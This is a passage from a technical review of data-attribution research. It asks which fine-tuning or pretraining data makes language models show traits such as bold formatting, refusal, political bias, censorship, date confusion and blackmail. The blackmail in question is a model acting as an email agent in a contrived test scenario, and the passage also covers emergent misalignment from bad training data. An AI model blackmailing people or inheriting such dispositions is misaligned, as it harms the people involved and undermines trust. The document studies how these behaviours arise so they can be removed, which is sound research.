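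The documents came from a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may instead have relied on a few rare documents that the sample missed. They think this is unlikely, partly because the sample contained worked answers to steps in many of the problems, and those documents ranked low. Their account fits less well with the finding that, for the larger model, the top documents held a greater share of the total influence for maths than for facts. This may be noise, since the top document for the maths problem with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to the question.

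### An attempt to filter habits out of Olmo 3

These are all estimates of influence on pretraining. Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, ran a more direct test in 2026 by filtering ordinary post-training data and retraining the model. They expected filtering to work and initially thought removing 5% or 10% of the data would be enough.

Repeating Olmo 3's full supervised fine-tuning was too expensive, so they made a "speed-run" version. They started from the 7-billion-parameter model after mid-training and trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample that preserved the mix of categories in Olmo's SFT data. They then chose seven behaviours that appeared stronger after fine-tuning:

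- bold text and other structured formatting
- "on the one hand, on the other hand" framing
- references to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- politically liberal answers
- answers friendly to the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour they wrote 100 test questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers against a rubric. Four kinds of attribution method then ranked all 25,000 examples:

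- EK-FAC estimated each example's influence on a set of target responses.
- A probe separated the activations of responses that Olmo 3 32B had written to show the behaviour strongly from those of responses written to lack it.
- An activation method measured how fine-tuning had changed the model's activations on questions that prompt the behaviour, and looked for training examples whose activations had changed in the same direction.
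- A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, read every example and rated it from −5 to 5.

For each method and behaviour, the researchers deleted the top 10% of examples, retrained the adapter from the same starting point, and compared the result with that of deleting a random 10%. They repeated this with 25%.

### The methods work when the bad data is known

Before using these methods on real habits, Rosser and Lee tested them on emergent misalignment. They mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chat examples. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.72% of the time. They then had each method choose 6,000 examples to delete:

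| Method of deletion | Bad finance examples deleted | Ordinary examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0% |
| Known source labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0% |

The judge found 97.3% of the bad examples and eliminated the misalignment, and the probe did nearly as well. EK-FAC did worse. It was clearly better than chance at finding bad examples, but it may have been no better than chance at reducing the misalignment. The measured difference between EK-FAC and random deletion was 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points because the test used 100 answers to each of eight questions.

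The activation method left more bad examples in the data than EK-FAC did, but the resulting model showed only half as much misalignment. Unless this is variation between training runs, some bad examples do more harm than others, and the activation method found more of the harmful ones. The probe's result is also surprising, because 1,417 bad examples survived, nearly a quarter of the remaining data. About 300 pieces of bad advice were enough for Paulo and colleagues' model, but its training data had no ordinary examples to dilute them. When benign data is mixed in, bad examples may therefore be much less redundant than they look when a model trains only on bad advice.

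This test shows that most of the methods can identify a known bad source and that removing it works. The test is generous, since half of the data was bad and each method could delete half of the full dataset. It doesn't show that deleting 10% of the data would have been enough.

### Six of the seven habits survive

On the real fine-tuning data, deleting the top 10% of examples did not beat random deletion for any behaviour except refusal, and deleting 25% didn't help much either. The only other notable result was that the probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks. But the model retrained on the probe-filtered data also scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours, so the retraining had apparently largely failed to turn it into an assistant.

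The clearest failure involved the model's habit of telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, used "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern". About 1.2% contained the word "feeling" anywhere. Deleting 2,500 examples, fifty times the number with that pairing, did not change how often the model validated feelings. If those 50 examples had been the main cause, any method that ranked them near the top should have reduced the habit. So either the methods missed them or, more plausibly, the habit doesn't depend on them.

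For both-sides framing, the researchers also deleted more and more of the data in the order the judge ranked it. The behaviour declined, but no faster than with random deletion. It seems to depend on the total amount of fine-tuning and hardly at all on which examples the model sees. This differs from the redundancy example, where nothing happens until the number of carriers falls below a threshold.

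Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Rosser and Lee trained the adapter on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. The models became more liberal and more inclined to present both sides, although debugging exercises contain little politics. They also used more bold formatting and validated feelings more often, but these increases were smaller than with the full data, and refusals did not increase.

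The researchers also tried editing the data instead of deleting it. In Olmo's training text, a pair of asterisks marks the start and end of bold type, so they stripped these marks from the training examples. The retrained model used bold in as many of its answers as before, even though it no longer had any bold text to imitate during fine-tuning. The edit left lists and headings in place, and perhaps the model had already learned to associate structured answers with bold type.

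Deleting the examples chosen by the probe or the judge reduced refusal more than deleting random examples did. Adding the top 25% of examples from these rankings to the coding-only data brought refusal back, to a higher level than in the model trained without the top 10%. Together, these results are good evidence that the examples cause refusal. The probe was also much cheaper than the judge.

The judge's instructions may explain some of the failures. Rosser and Lee told it to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical acceptance of the user's assumptions. Only the rubric changed between behaviours, and looking for deference seems a poor way to find the causes of bold formatting. The instructions also said that most standard coding answers should score zero, yet coding examples alone brought out most of the behaviours. But the instructions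 can't explain why the probe, the activation method and EK-FAC also failed.

### Did fine-tuning teach the habits or bring them out?

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach each habit through weak signals spread across nearly all the data, including the code. Alternatively, the mid-trained model may already have the habits as part of an assistant persona, and fine-tuning on almost any set of helpful answers brings out the whole persona.

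The second explanation fits what is known about Olmo's training. The mid-training data already included Tulu 3, a dataset that the developers reused to make the SFT data. The model had therefore seen many examples of assistant responses before Rosser and Lee's experiment began.

To test this, the researchers had to separate a change in habits from a change in the ability to answer questions at all. The mid-trained model often drifts off the question after a sentence, which can keep it from showing behaviours such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Only 14.5% of its responses were usable assistant answers, compared with 49% for the speed-run model. The researchers tried starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay", a common opening, and separately looked only at its usable answers. Both methods brought it closer to the fine-tuned model on the seven behaviours, except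 that the "Okay" opening had no effect on refusal. The gap closed completely for some behaviours but remained substantial for bold formatting, validated feelings and refusal, the same three behaviours that were weaker after coding-only training.

In a further test, they cut off the published Olmo model's responses just before one of the behaviours appeared and had the mid-trained model continue, and it usually produced the behaviour by itself. The exceptions were validating feelings and refusing, which fine-tuning does seem to have taught.

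Rosser and Lee also repeated part of the study from an earlier checkpoint that had gone through pretraining but not mid-training. This model needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially when they deleted 10% of the data to make the model validate feelings less. Training on a narrow subject also reproduced the full model's behaviour less closely. The persona explanation predicts both results, because when the checkpoint has less of an assistant persona for fine-tuning to bring out, more depends on the particular examples. However, the models with weaker habits were often worse assistants in general, so part of the apparent improvement from filtering may only reflect that.

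The persona explanation seems better for both-sides framing, liberal answers and the other generic habits. It explains the coding results without assuming that programming exercises contain hidden political content. The faint-signal explanation is still possible, because a few models wrote all the SFT answers and their style might be present throughout, but the mid-trained model's own behaviour makes it less necessary.

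The habit of validating feelings is harder to explain. Fine-tuning seems to have taught it, yet deleting the most likely sources didn't weaken it in the main experiment. It is the study's best candidate for a truly diffuse cause. But deletion partly succeeded from the earlier checkpoint, which suggests that the model's existing persona helps sustain the habit once the obvious examples are gone.

An investigator's next step depends on which explanation is right. If faint signals add up, adding up better attribution scores for each dataset could still reveal a source. If fine-tuning only brings out an existing persona, almost every example pushes in the same direction by a similar amount, so a ranking of them mostly reflects noise. The investigator would then need to look at the mid-training data, which none of the rankings in this study covered.

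### How far the result extends

This was a short project on a small model, and the speed-run setup probably favours bringing out existing behaviour over teaching new behaviour, because a small adapter trained on 1% of the data has limited room to learn. The published Olmo model gave usable assistant answers 98% of the time, twice as often as the speed-run version. Full fine-tuning might teach more habits through specific examples, which would make attribution more useful. But it would also use about a hundred times as much data, so more examples could teach the same habit.

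The tests could also have missed modest effects. If a judge marks a behaviour as present or absent in 100 answers from each of two models, and it appears in about half of them, the difference between the models' rates has a standard error of around seven percentage points. A filter ten points better than random deletion could easily look useless. The overall pattern is less uncertain, since a consistent advantage should have shown up somewhere across six behaviours and four methods.

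Most of the seven behaviours are harmless habits one would expect from any chatbot, so they may not be a good guide to dangerous ones. Refusal is the most directly related to safety, and it was the one researchers could trace. A rare and distinctive failure might similarly depend on a distinctive part of the data. Yet Google DeepMind reports that filtering SFT data often works surprisingly poorly for Gemini too, including for safety-relevant properties, so the problem extends beyond harmless habits such as bold type and polite phrases.

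Filtering has worked better for removing knowledge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered dangerous biology out of pretraining data, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of biorisk papers. All the models improved on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably lower than those that had seen the material in pretraining. A model can apparently pick up a chatbot's manner from almost any example of a chatbot, but it can't produce detailed laboratory knowledge that it never acquired. The developers didn't rely on attribution to decide what to filter, since they already knew which subject they wanted to remove.

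Attribution has had some success with a diffuse ability. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace* (2026) describes work by Matlin and Chakraborty on Olmo 3's social reasoning, its ability to interpret people's beliefs, emotions and intentions. The pretraining data contains about 1.26 billion documents, so they sampled 5.68 million across 576 categories and combined the influence scores within each category. Answers to social reasoning questions depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support threads and other writing about people, while scientific reasoning and factual knowledge depended more on expository text.

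Matlin and Chakraborty then made the model "unlearn" the literature documents with the highest scores. Its social reasoning declined more than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This comparison is stricter than one with random documents from the whole corpus, because a method that only recognised literature would have failed it. Unlearning is a substitute for retraining that needs less computation, but it may not have the same effect as never training on the documents. Matlin and Chakraborty also had an advantage over Rosser and Lee because they looked for the source of an ability in the pretraining data, where the model probably acquired it.

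## Can replacing data reveal a source that removing data does not?

A developer can keep the prompt from a suspicious training example and replace the response, instead of deleting the whole example. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team used this approach on Gemini 3 Flash. Two unwanted traits persisted when the team deleted a few hundred prompts, but disappeared when it kept those prompts and used a different model's responses. Some failed filtering experiments may therefore have missed a real source. But replacement removes the original response and also adds a new one, and it is not obvious which of these affects the model.

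### Three traits and seven explanations

The team studied three traits that Gemini has after supervised fine-tuning and that other models mostly lack. The first is negative emotion, which the team measured by repeatedly telling the model that it was wrong and having a judge model rate the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. The second is date confusion, where Gemini doubts that the year is 2026. The team measured this with 800 requests to summarise documents from 2026. The third is blackmail in the contrived scenario, where a model working as an email agent learns about an executive's affair.

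Google DeepMind had already traced most of Gemini's safety properties to SFT, so the natural remedy was to filter out SFT responses that showed a trait. The team listed seven possible reasons why such filtering often fails:

- Some examples contain a very mild form of the trait. The filter misses them, and the model generalises from the mild form to the strong one.
- The trait passes from teacher to student through unrelated data. This is subliminal learning, which researchers have mostly seen between models that began with the same weights.
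- The model learned a "Gemini" character in pretraining. SFT data that identifies the model as Gemini brings out that character, traits included.
- The SFT data as a whole fits a certain kind of assistant, and that kind of assistant also has the trait. Filtering leaves most of the evidence for it in place.
- The SFT prompts don't cover situations like the test, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining.
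- Some prompts distort the model however well the responses handle them. A model trained only on trick questions might behave strangely even if every answer were perfect.
- Pretraining fixed the trait so firmly that any SFT data would produce an assistant with it.

### Mixing two training pipelines

To narrow the list, the team built hybrids of Gemini's training pipeline and Olmo 3's. Olmo differs from Gemini in its base model, SFT prompts and responses, and the finished model doesn't show the traits. Every hybrid started from the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash and used the same 10,000 Olmo prompts. Only the responses varied, and they were either Olmo's originals or new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

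If a trait persists with Olmo's prompts and responses, it probably comes from pretraining, perhaps because the prompts don't specify the behaviour. If it disappears with Olmo's responses and returns with Gemini's, the responses must be the cause, because nothing else has changed.

Training on Gemini's responses brought back date confusion, as it had blackmail. Students trained on Kimi's and GLM's responses also tended to score higher or lower in line with their teachers, so the result was not specific to Olmo's responses. Pretraining and the choice of prompts are therefore poor explanations for these two traits. Subliminal learning also looks unlikely, since Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. The students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail, so they were not simply copying.

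Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher made little difference. The team suspects that something about Gemini's own SFT prompts is responsible. They may leave the right behaviour unclear, or Gemini may have written frustrated responses only to those prompts. The base model seems to matter too, because Olmo's base model showed less negative emotion than Gemini's after training on Olmo data. A single "Gemini" character is unlikely to explain three traits that respond so differently to the same changes. For blackmail and date confusion, the remaining candidate explanations are mild examples and an assistant persona that fits the data as a whole.

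One weakness is that Olmo may avoid blackmail because it lacks the ability, since it hardly ever noticed the opportunity. However, Gemini noticed the opportunity only slightly less often after training on Olmo's responses, and of the models that noticed it, the retrained Gemini was the least likely to blackmail. Olmo's responses therefore seem to have changed Gemini's willingness to blackmail, not just its competence.

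### Swapping the answers to a few hundred prompts

The team then mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses within one dataset. When they mixed them at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses. The trend for blackmail was noisier, and blackmail seemed to require fewer Gemini responses.

Next they guessed which kinds of prompt might matter and had a judge model find them. One of the two models mentioned a date in response to 734 of the 10,000 prompts, roleplayed in response to 540, refused 210, and mentioned in response to 2,327 that it might be in a simulation. For most groups they did four training runs. Two runs used one model's responses for prompts in the group and the other model's responses for the rest. The other two removed the group, one from the Gemini data and one from the Olmo data.

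Date confusion depended on which model answered the 734 date prompts. It appeared when Gemini answered them and Olmo answered the rest, but not when the team swapped the two models. Blackmail depended on the 540 roleplay prompts in the same way. Yet deleting either group from the Gemini data had almost no effect.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose each roleplay prompt counts 100 times as much as any other prompt in the blackmail test, and the blackmail rate is proportional to the weighted share of Gemini responses. The 540 roleplay prompts then have a total weight of 54,000, and the other 9,460 have a total weight of 9,460:

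| Roleplay prompts | Other prompts | Weighted share of Gemini responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Gemini's responses | 100% |
| Deleted | Gemini's responses | 100% |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | 15% |
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | 85% |
| Deleted | Olmo's responses | 0% |

Deleting the roleplay examples has no effect because every remaining response still comes from Gemini. Without them, the student generalises from the nearest remaining examples when it roleplays. Replacing them with Olmo's responses gives it something else to generalise from. The toy model reproduces the pattern of the four runs, but it is too simple. It treats every Gemini response as equally bad and predicts a straight line for random mixtures, which fits date confusion better than blackmail.

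In the all-Gemini dataset, even a perfect removal score would be zero for every example, including the roleplay prompts, although replacing the responses to those prompts would cut the behaviour by 85%.

The team considers removal-based attribution poorly suited to blackmail for much the same reason. Swapping also lets researchers replace as much of the data as they like without changing the prompts, and it avoids the overfitting that comes from training on a small remainder. A swapped response changes the model more than a missing one does, so the effect is easier to distinguish from noise. The team compares this to activation patching, a technique for finding out what a part of a network does. Researchers learn more by copying in activations from a different prompt than by setting them to zero.

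The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to roleplay, and that a student that learns to roleplay also learns to blackmail. Date confusion comes most strongly from the date prompts, but it is consistent enough with the rest of Gemini's responses that it persists without them. The team can't say whether the student still picks up the trait through mild examples or through a persona.

### An attempt to reproduce the results with open models

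In *Hereditary Weights*, a follow-up with open models, Conmy trained LoRA adapters on various teachers' responses to 20,000 prompts with the same mix as Olmo's SFT data. He published 77 sets of the resulting weights, which anyone can inspect.

For blackmail, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run of the version he used. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. A judge model flagged 844 prompts, or 4.2%, as related to roleplay. He tried deleting them, and separately replaced Gemma's answers with answers from Qwen3.5-9B, a model that blackmailed in only 2% of runs:

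| Nemotron's training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 4.7% |
| Gemma's responses to all prompts | 25.8% |
| Roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Qwen's responses to the roleplay prompts | 8.7% |

Replacing 4.2% of the responses removed about four fifths of the increase, while deleting them removed none of it. The 25.8% figure comes from 450 test runs across three training seeds, with rates between 21% and 31%, so random variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the drop to 8.7%. This is good support for Google DeepMind's result, from a different teacher, student and replacement model. But blackmail did not transfer when Conmy used the base version of Qwen3.5-9B as the student instead of Nemotron; the rate stayed between 0 and 1%. Nemotron had also already been post-trained, so the experiment differs from training a base model into an assistant.

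Negative emotion also persisted after the responses showing it were removed. Conmy trained the Qwen base model on responses from Gemma 3 27B after removing 1,011 in which a judge had found even slight negative emotion. The student averaged 0.68 on the ten-point scale. Removing all 1,988 responses flagged in any of several judge passes lowered this only to 0.63. Both scores were well above that of a student trained on Llama's responses, so the choice of teacher mattered here, unlike in the Gemini experiments, possibly because Gemma 3's responses are unusually negative. Conmy also removed every response that mentioned Google or Gemma. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but stayed just as negative, which is evidence against the idea that it was playing a character it knew from pretraining.

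Date confusion is harder to confirm outside Google. A reader of the Google DeepMind post found that Gemma models doubted the date only a little more than Qwen did. Conmy found no date confusion in 704 responses from older Google models, but his test also failed to detect it in Gemini 3 Flash, so the test may have been too weak.

Conmy's most striking result concerns Chinese political censorship. Qwen3.5-9B, the teacher, denied about 44% of the documented facts in questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The base version of Llama 3.2 3B denied about 1%. A judge found only 4 of the teacher's 20,000 training responses to be sensitive in this way, and Conmy deleted them. After training on the rest, Llama still denied about 35% of the facts.

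He then wrote 660 prompts about China and added them to the training data. The student denied 48% of the facts when Qwen supplied the answers to these prompts, but only about 5% when the answers came from Gemma 3, an honest teacher on this subject. So about 3% of the data largely determined the result, although the student had learned to deny the facts without these prompts.

### A student that did not inherit censorship

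CTGT, a company that builds specialised models for financial firms, got the opposite result in July 2026. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a heavily censored Chinese model. They tested the student with 152 pairs of questions, each matching a sensitive subject in China with a similar one elsewhere. One pair asked about the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four judge models from different American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

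The gap between the two scores in each pair was used as the measure because it separates censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss grim subjects. On the 76 most political pairs, DeepSeek's average gap was 45.45 points. The average was 0.43 for the original GPT-OSS and −1.39 for the version trained on DeepSeek's responses, so there was no sign that censorship had transferred.

CTGT has a commercial interest in reassuring companies about distillation (training one model on another's outputs), although Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the models CTGT sells don't use Chinese ones. CTGT also published its questions, judging instructions, code and models, so others can repeat the test. The larger problem is that the result covers only one teacher and one student. Semafor also points out that it doesn't establish why the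 censorship failed to transfer.

Discussing its work *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, CTGT says this result was to be expected because the training data contained nothing sensitive about China and the two models started from different weights. Neither reason seems sufficient, since Conmy's data also contained almost nothing about China, and his teacher and student also came from different families.

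Other differences seem more likely to matter. CTGT's data covered one narrow subject, while Conmy's 20,000 prompts covered everything in Olmo's mix. GPT-OSS had already learned how to answer political questions, and financial exercises were unlikely to change its answers. Conmy's Llama was a small base model that learned to be an assistant from Qwen's responses alone. If this is right, a developer who distils a narrow skill into a finished assistant runs less risk than one who uses another model's responses to turn a base model into an assistant. Varying the subject and the student model separately would test this.

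### Rewriting the examples that influence functions choose

In all these experiments, people guessed which prompts to change. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to select them instead. Their main target was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the SFT data of four open models (1 to 7 billion parameters) by estimated effect on abstention. They took the 2.5% of examples at each end of the ranking and tried deleting them, counting them double, and keeping the prompts but writing new responses. They did the same with random examples for comparison.

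Deleting the examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the responses with abstentions made all four models abstain more, and replacing them with attempts to answer made them abstain less. These effects were usually larger than those of rewriting random examples.

They repeated the experiment on refusals of harmful requests with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The table shows some results for the examples that influence functions ranked highest for promoting refusal. WildJailbreak and HarmBench test whether the model resists harmful requests, and XSTest checks for needless refusals of safe ones. Higher scores are better on all three.

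| Change to 2.5% of the data | Examples chosen by | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Deleted | Influence | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Deleted | Chance | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Influence | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Chance | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewritten to comply | Influence | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
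| Rewritten to comply | Chance | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

Deleting the examples chosen by influence score weakened refusal slightly less than deleting random ones, so deletion alone would have suggested that the scores were useless. Replacing responses with new refusals showed that the scores did contain some information. This raised the WildJailbreak score by about nine points when the prompts were chosen by influence score, and hardly at all when they were chosen at random.

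The advantage is less clear for responses that comply. On WildJailbreak, random examples did almost as much damage as the chosen ones, so teaching a model to comply anywhere may be enough to weaken its refusals. The XSTest score also halved when safety improved. Luo and colleagues attribute this drop to needless refusals, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the score fell just as far when they taught the model to comply.

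Influence functions also seem to find something that a probe misses. The researchers fitted a direction in the model's activations to unanswerable questions and rewrote the training examples that scored highest on it. This worked about as well as using influence functions for making the model abstain less, but much worse for making it abstain more. Many of the examples selected by the probe probably contained abstentions already, so rewriting them could add little.

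Luo and colleagues are careful not to present rewriting as a test of the influence formula's predictions. The formula estimates the effect of the old response, but they replaced that response with a new one. A question about the social security number of Alice from Wonderland is a good example for teaching a model to abstain, whether or not the old answer had affected the model.

### Does a successful swap find the cause?

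The same ambiguity affects every swap. Let Δ(x, y) be the effect of including prompt x with response y in the training data. For small changes, where effects add up, the change in the behaviour is

deletion: −Δ(x, y)

replacement of y with y′: Δ(x, y′) − Δ(x, y).

Deleting a response tests only the effect of the old response, while replacing it also tests the effect of the new one. Conmy's measurements roughly separate these effects. Deleting Gemma's roleplay answers raised the blackmail rate by 0.4 percentage points, and putting Qwen's answers in their place then lowered it by 17.5 points. Taken literally, these figures mean that the old answers caused none of the blackmail and the new ones suppressed it.

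That reading may be wrong, because the toy model shows the same pattern even though its roleplay answers alone could produce most of the behaviour. When Google DeepMind did the reverse swap, putting Gemini's roleplay responses into a dataset that was otherwise Olmo's, blackmail appeared. Those responses can therefore cause the behaviour when added to clean data, but they are not the only cause, since it also occurs without them. For date confusion the source looks more specific, because none of the other groups the team tested changed it more than their size would predict.

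Training on honest answers to Conmy's 660 questions about China nearly eliminated the student's denials but did not reveal their source. The questions were not in the original data, so they can't have taught the student to deny anything. The source was somewhere in Qwen's ordinary responses. Early follow-up work suggests it may be general political content, but nobody has established this. Conmy compares such fixes to whack-a-mole. A developer who patches one subject can't be sure that the same disposition won't show up in another.

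Searching the text for a source could also be a mistake, because "there may be nothing to localize" (*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, 2026). Distillation may move a student's weights towards its teacher's, and models with similar weights may share behaviour that never appears in the training text. This explanation seems less plausible for Gemini, because the teacher and student started from different weights and a few hundred of the 10,000 prompts had much more effect than the rest.

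The kind of replacement matters too. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one inclined to avoid it. They then trained other models on each version's correct answers to the same science and reasoning questions. In tests where an agent had to choose between its goal and people's welfare, a Qwen2.5-7B student of the cautious teacher avoided harm 59% of the time, compared with 31% for a student of the other teacher. The difference persisted when a different model rewrote the answers before training, and the rewriter sometimes passed on tendencies of its own. Paraphrasing therefore isn't enough to remove a teacher's influence, and a poisoned replacement teacher would introduce new problems. Conmy used fresh answers to the original prompts, from a model that rarely blackmailed. Google DeepMind used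 Olmo's existing answers, which had not passed on blackmail or date confusion when Gemini trained on them.

Tang and Yen also had some success with removing tokens instead of whole examples. They found the positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, about 2% of the total, and excluded them from the training loss. This narrowed the gap between the two Qwen students from 27.7 percentage points to 19.6, and the gap between the students based on IBM's Granite from 23.5 to 9.5. Excluding the same number of random positions did not narrow either gap by much. So part of the source was removable, but finding it required two versions of the teacher that differed mainly in the trait, which a developer rarely has.

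A developer who wants to find a source, and not only fix the behaviour, should therefore run the swap in both directions and compare it with a swap of the same number of random prompts. The developer still has to decide which prompts to try. Google DeepMind's team and Conmy started from ideas about what might matter, and the link between roleplay and blackmail was not obvious to Conmy beforehand. Testing each new idea requires several training runs.

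Attribution could help by scoring the swap itself. Influence functions can estimate the effect of a response that isn't in the training data, so a developer with two sets of answers could compute Δ(x, y′) − Δ(x, y) for all 10,000 prompts and retrain only on the most promising swaps. In the toy model, this would rank the roleplay prompts far above the others, even though every removal score is zero. Luo and colleagues similarly rescored their chosen examples with abstentions in place of the original answers. The scores rose sharply, and they changed sign for the examples that had seemed to discourage abstention, consistent with the results of retraining. But Luo and colleagues knew what a better answer looked like. With blackmail, the developer would have to rely on a second model's answers, and the useful difference between the two sets might be too small for the scores to detect.

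## Which training stage does a failure come from, and can attribution tell?

In 2026, two developers explained why their models attempt blackmail in tests, and they seemed to attribute it to different stages of training. Google DeepMind's swap experiments showed that the responses in the fine-tuning data largely determined whether Gemini attempted blackmail. Anthropic said the behaviour in its Claude models originally came from internet text, which is used in pretraining. Both explanations could be right, since one stage can supply a tendency that another brings out or suppresses, but the usual attribution methods can't check this because they treat training as a single stage.

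### Influence across two stages

The influence formula applies to a model at the minimum of one loss on one dataset. An assistant's final weights are at best near a minimum of the last stage's loss, and the pretraining loss may have a nonzero gradient there. For a pretraining document, the formula estimates the effect of training the final model slightly more on that document, rather than the effect of leaving it out of pretraining and then running the later stages.

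Later stages can also cancel the effects of earlier ones. Chen, Si and colleagues point out in *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020) that if the fine-tuning loss were strongly convex, with a single minimum, fine-tuning would end at the same weights wherever it started, so no pretraining document would affect the finished model.

In practice fine-tuning usually ends close to where it began, and Chen and colleagues build this into the maths. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, adapt the method to language models. Both treat fine-tuning as a search for the weights θ_ft that minimise

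F(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖².

F is the fine-tuning loss, θ_pt is the pretrained weights, and α sets how strongly the model stays near them. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so

∇F(θ_ft) + α(θ_ft − θ_pt) = 0.

Now give a pretraining document z a little extra weight ε. Differentiating with respect to ε gives

(H_ft + αI) dθ_ft/dε = α dθ_pt/dε,

where H_ft is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. The ordinary influence formula supplies the change in the pretrained weights, −H_pt⁻¹ ∇L_pt(z). The effect on a behaviour φ of the finished model is therefore

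dφ/dε = −α ∇φᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L_pt(z).

The factor α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹ is the only addition to the single-stage formula. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature h, it equals α/(h + α), the share of the pretraining effect that remains after fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning data doesn't constrain the model in that direction, h is zero and the whole effect remains. If h is nine times α, only a tenth remains. On this account, pretraining data therefore matters most for behaviour that post-training leaves unconstrained.

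Chen and colleagues tested their scores on small image networks. They pretrained a network to tell birds from frogs, fine-tuned it on eight other kinds of image, and repeated both stages with individual pretraining examples removed. The scores correlated with the actual change in loss at 0.62 when fine-tuning froze the pretrained layers, and at 0.40 when it updated them. Tripling the number of fine-tuning examples and steps cut the average size of the scores from 0.22 to 0.15, which fits the idea that later training dilutes earlier influence. Removing the most harmful tenth of the pretraining data raised accuracy only slightly, from 58.15% to 58.36%.

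Bao and colleagues checked the closeness assumption on two pairs of open language models with up to about 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had changed the weights by at most 8% of their overall size. This supports the assumption that the weights stay close, but a small change in the weights can still change behaviour a great deal. Frontier post-training is also much more extensive than the fine-tuning of these older models.

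In a fact-tracing test on a 560-million-parameter model, Bao and colleagues found more of the supporting sentences with two-stage scores than with single-stage scores or keyword search. Most of that advantage disappeared with a larger damping term. They also traced a 3-billion-parameter model's answer that fortune cookies came from China. The highest-scoring Wikipedia article said that the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and described a similar cookie from nineteenth-century Kyoto. Training on that article might still have led the model to associate fortune cookies with China. But they had already narrowed the candidates to documents that resembled the query, so any top result would have looked relevant.

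None of these experiments involved a safety failure or more than two stages. Each extra stage adds another curvature matrix and another assumption that the weights changed little. SOURCE is better suited to several stages because it divides the training run into segments, but it is much slower than EK-FAC.

### When the model writes its own training data

Reinforcement learning poses another problem because the model generates its own training examples, called rollouts, so there is no fixed dataset to delete an example from.

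Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid this problem by looking at one round of training at a time in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that alternates between collecting rollouts and updating the model. The rollouts are fixed within a round, so the researchers can use a version of TracIn to score each one's influence on a target such as expected reward. Filtering out rollouts with negative scores let small game-playing and robot-control models match ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. But the researchers acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, because they leave out a rollout's effects on later rounds.

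Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define the missing counterfactual. Remove one use of a rollout from one update, replay the rest of training, let the altered model generate its own later rollouts, and measure the change in the final behaviour. To estimate this without retraining, they track Δ, the shift in the weights that the removal causes. Each update in a later round changes the shift according to

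Δ_new = A Δ_old + B Δ_start.

A, which Liu and colleagues call the optimization effect, describes how the update would carry the shift forward if the rollouts stayed the same. B, which they call the sampling effect, describes the extra change that comes from different rollouts. Δ_start is the shift at the start of the round, when the model generates the rollouts.

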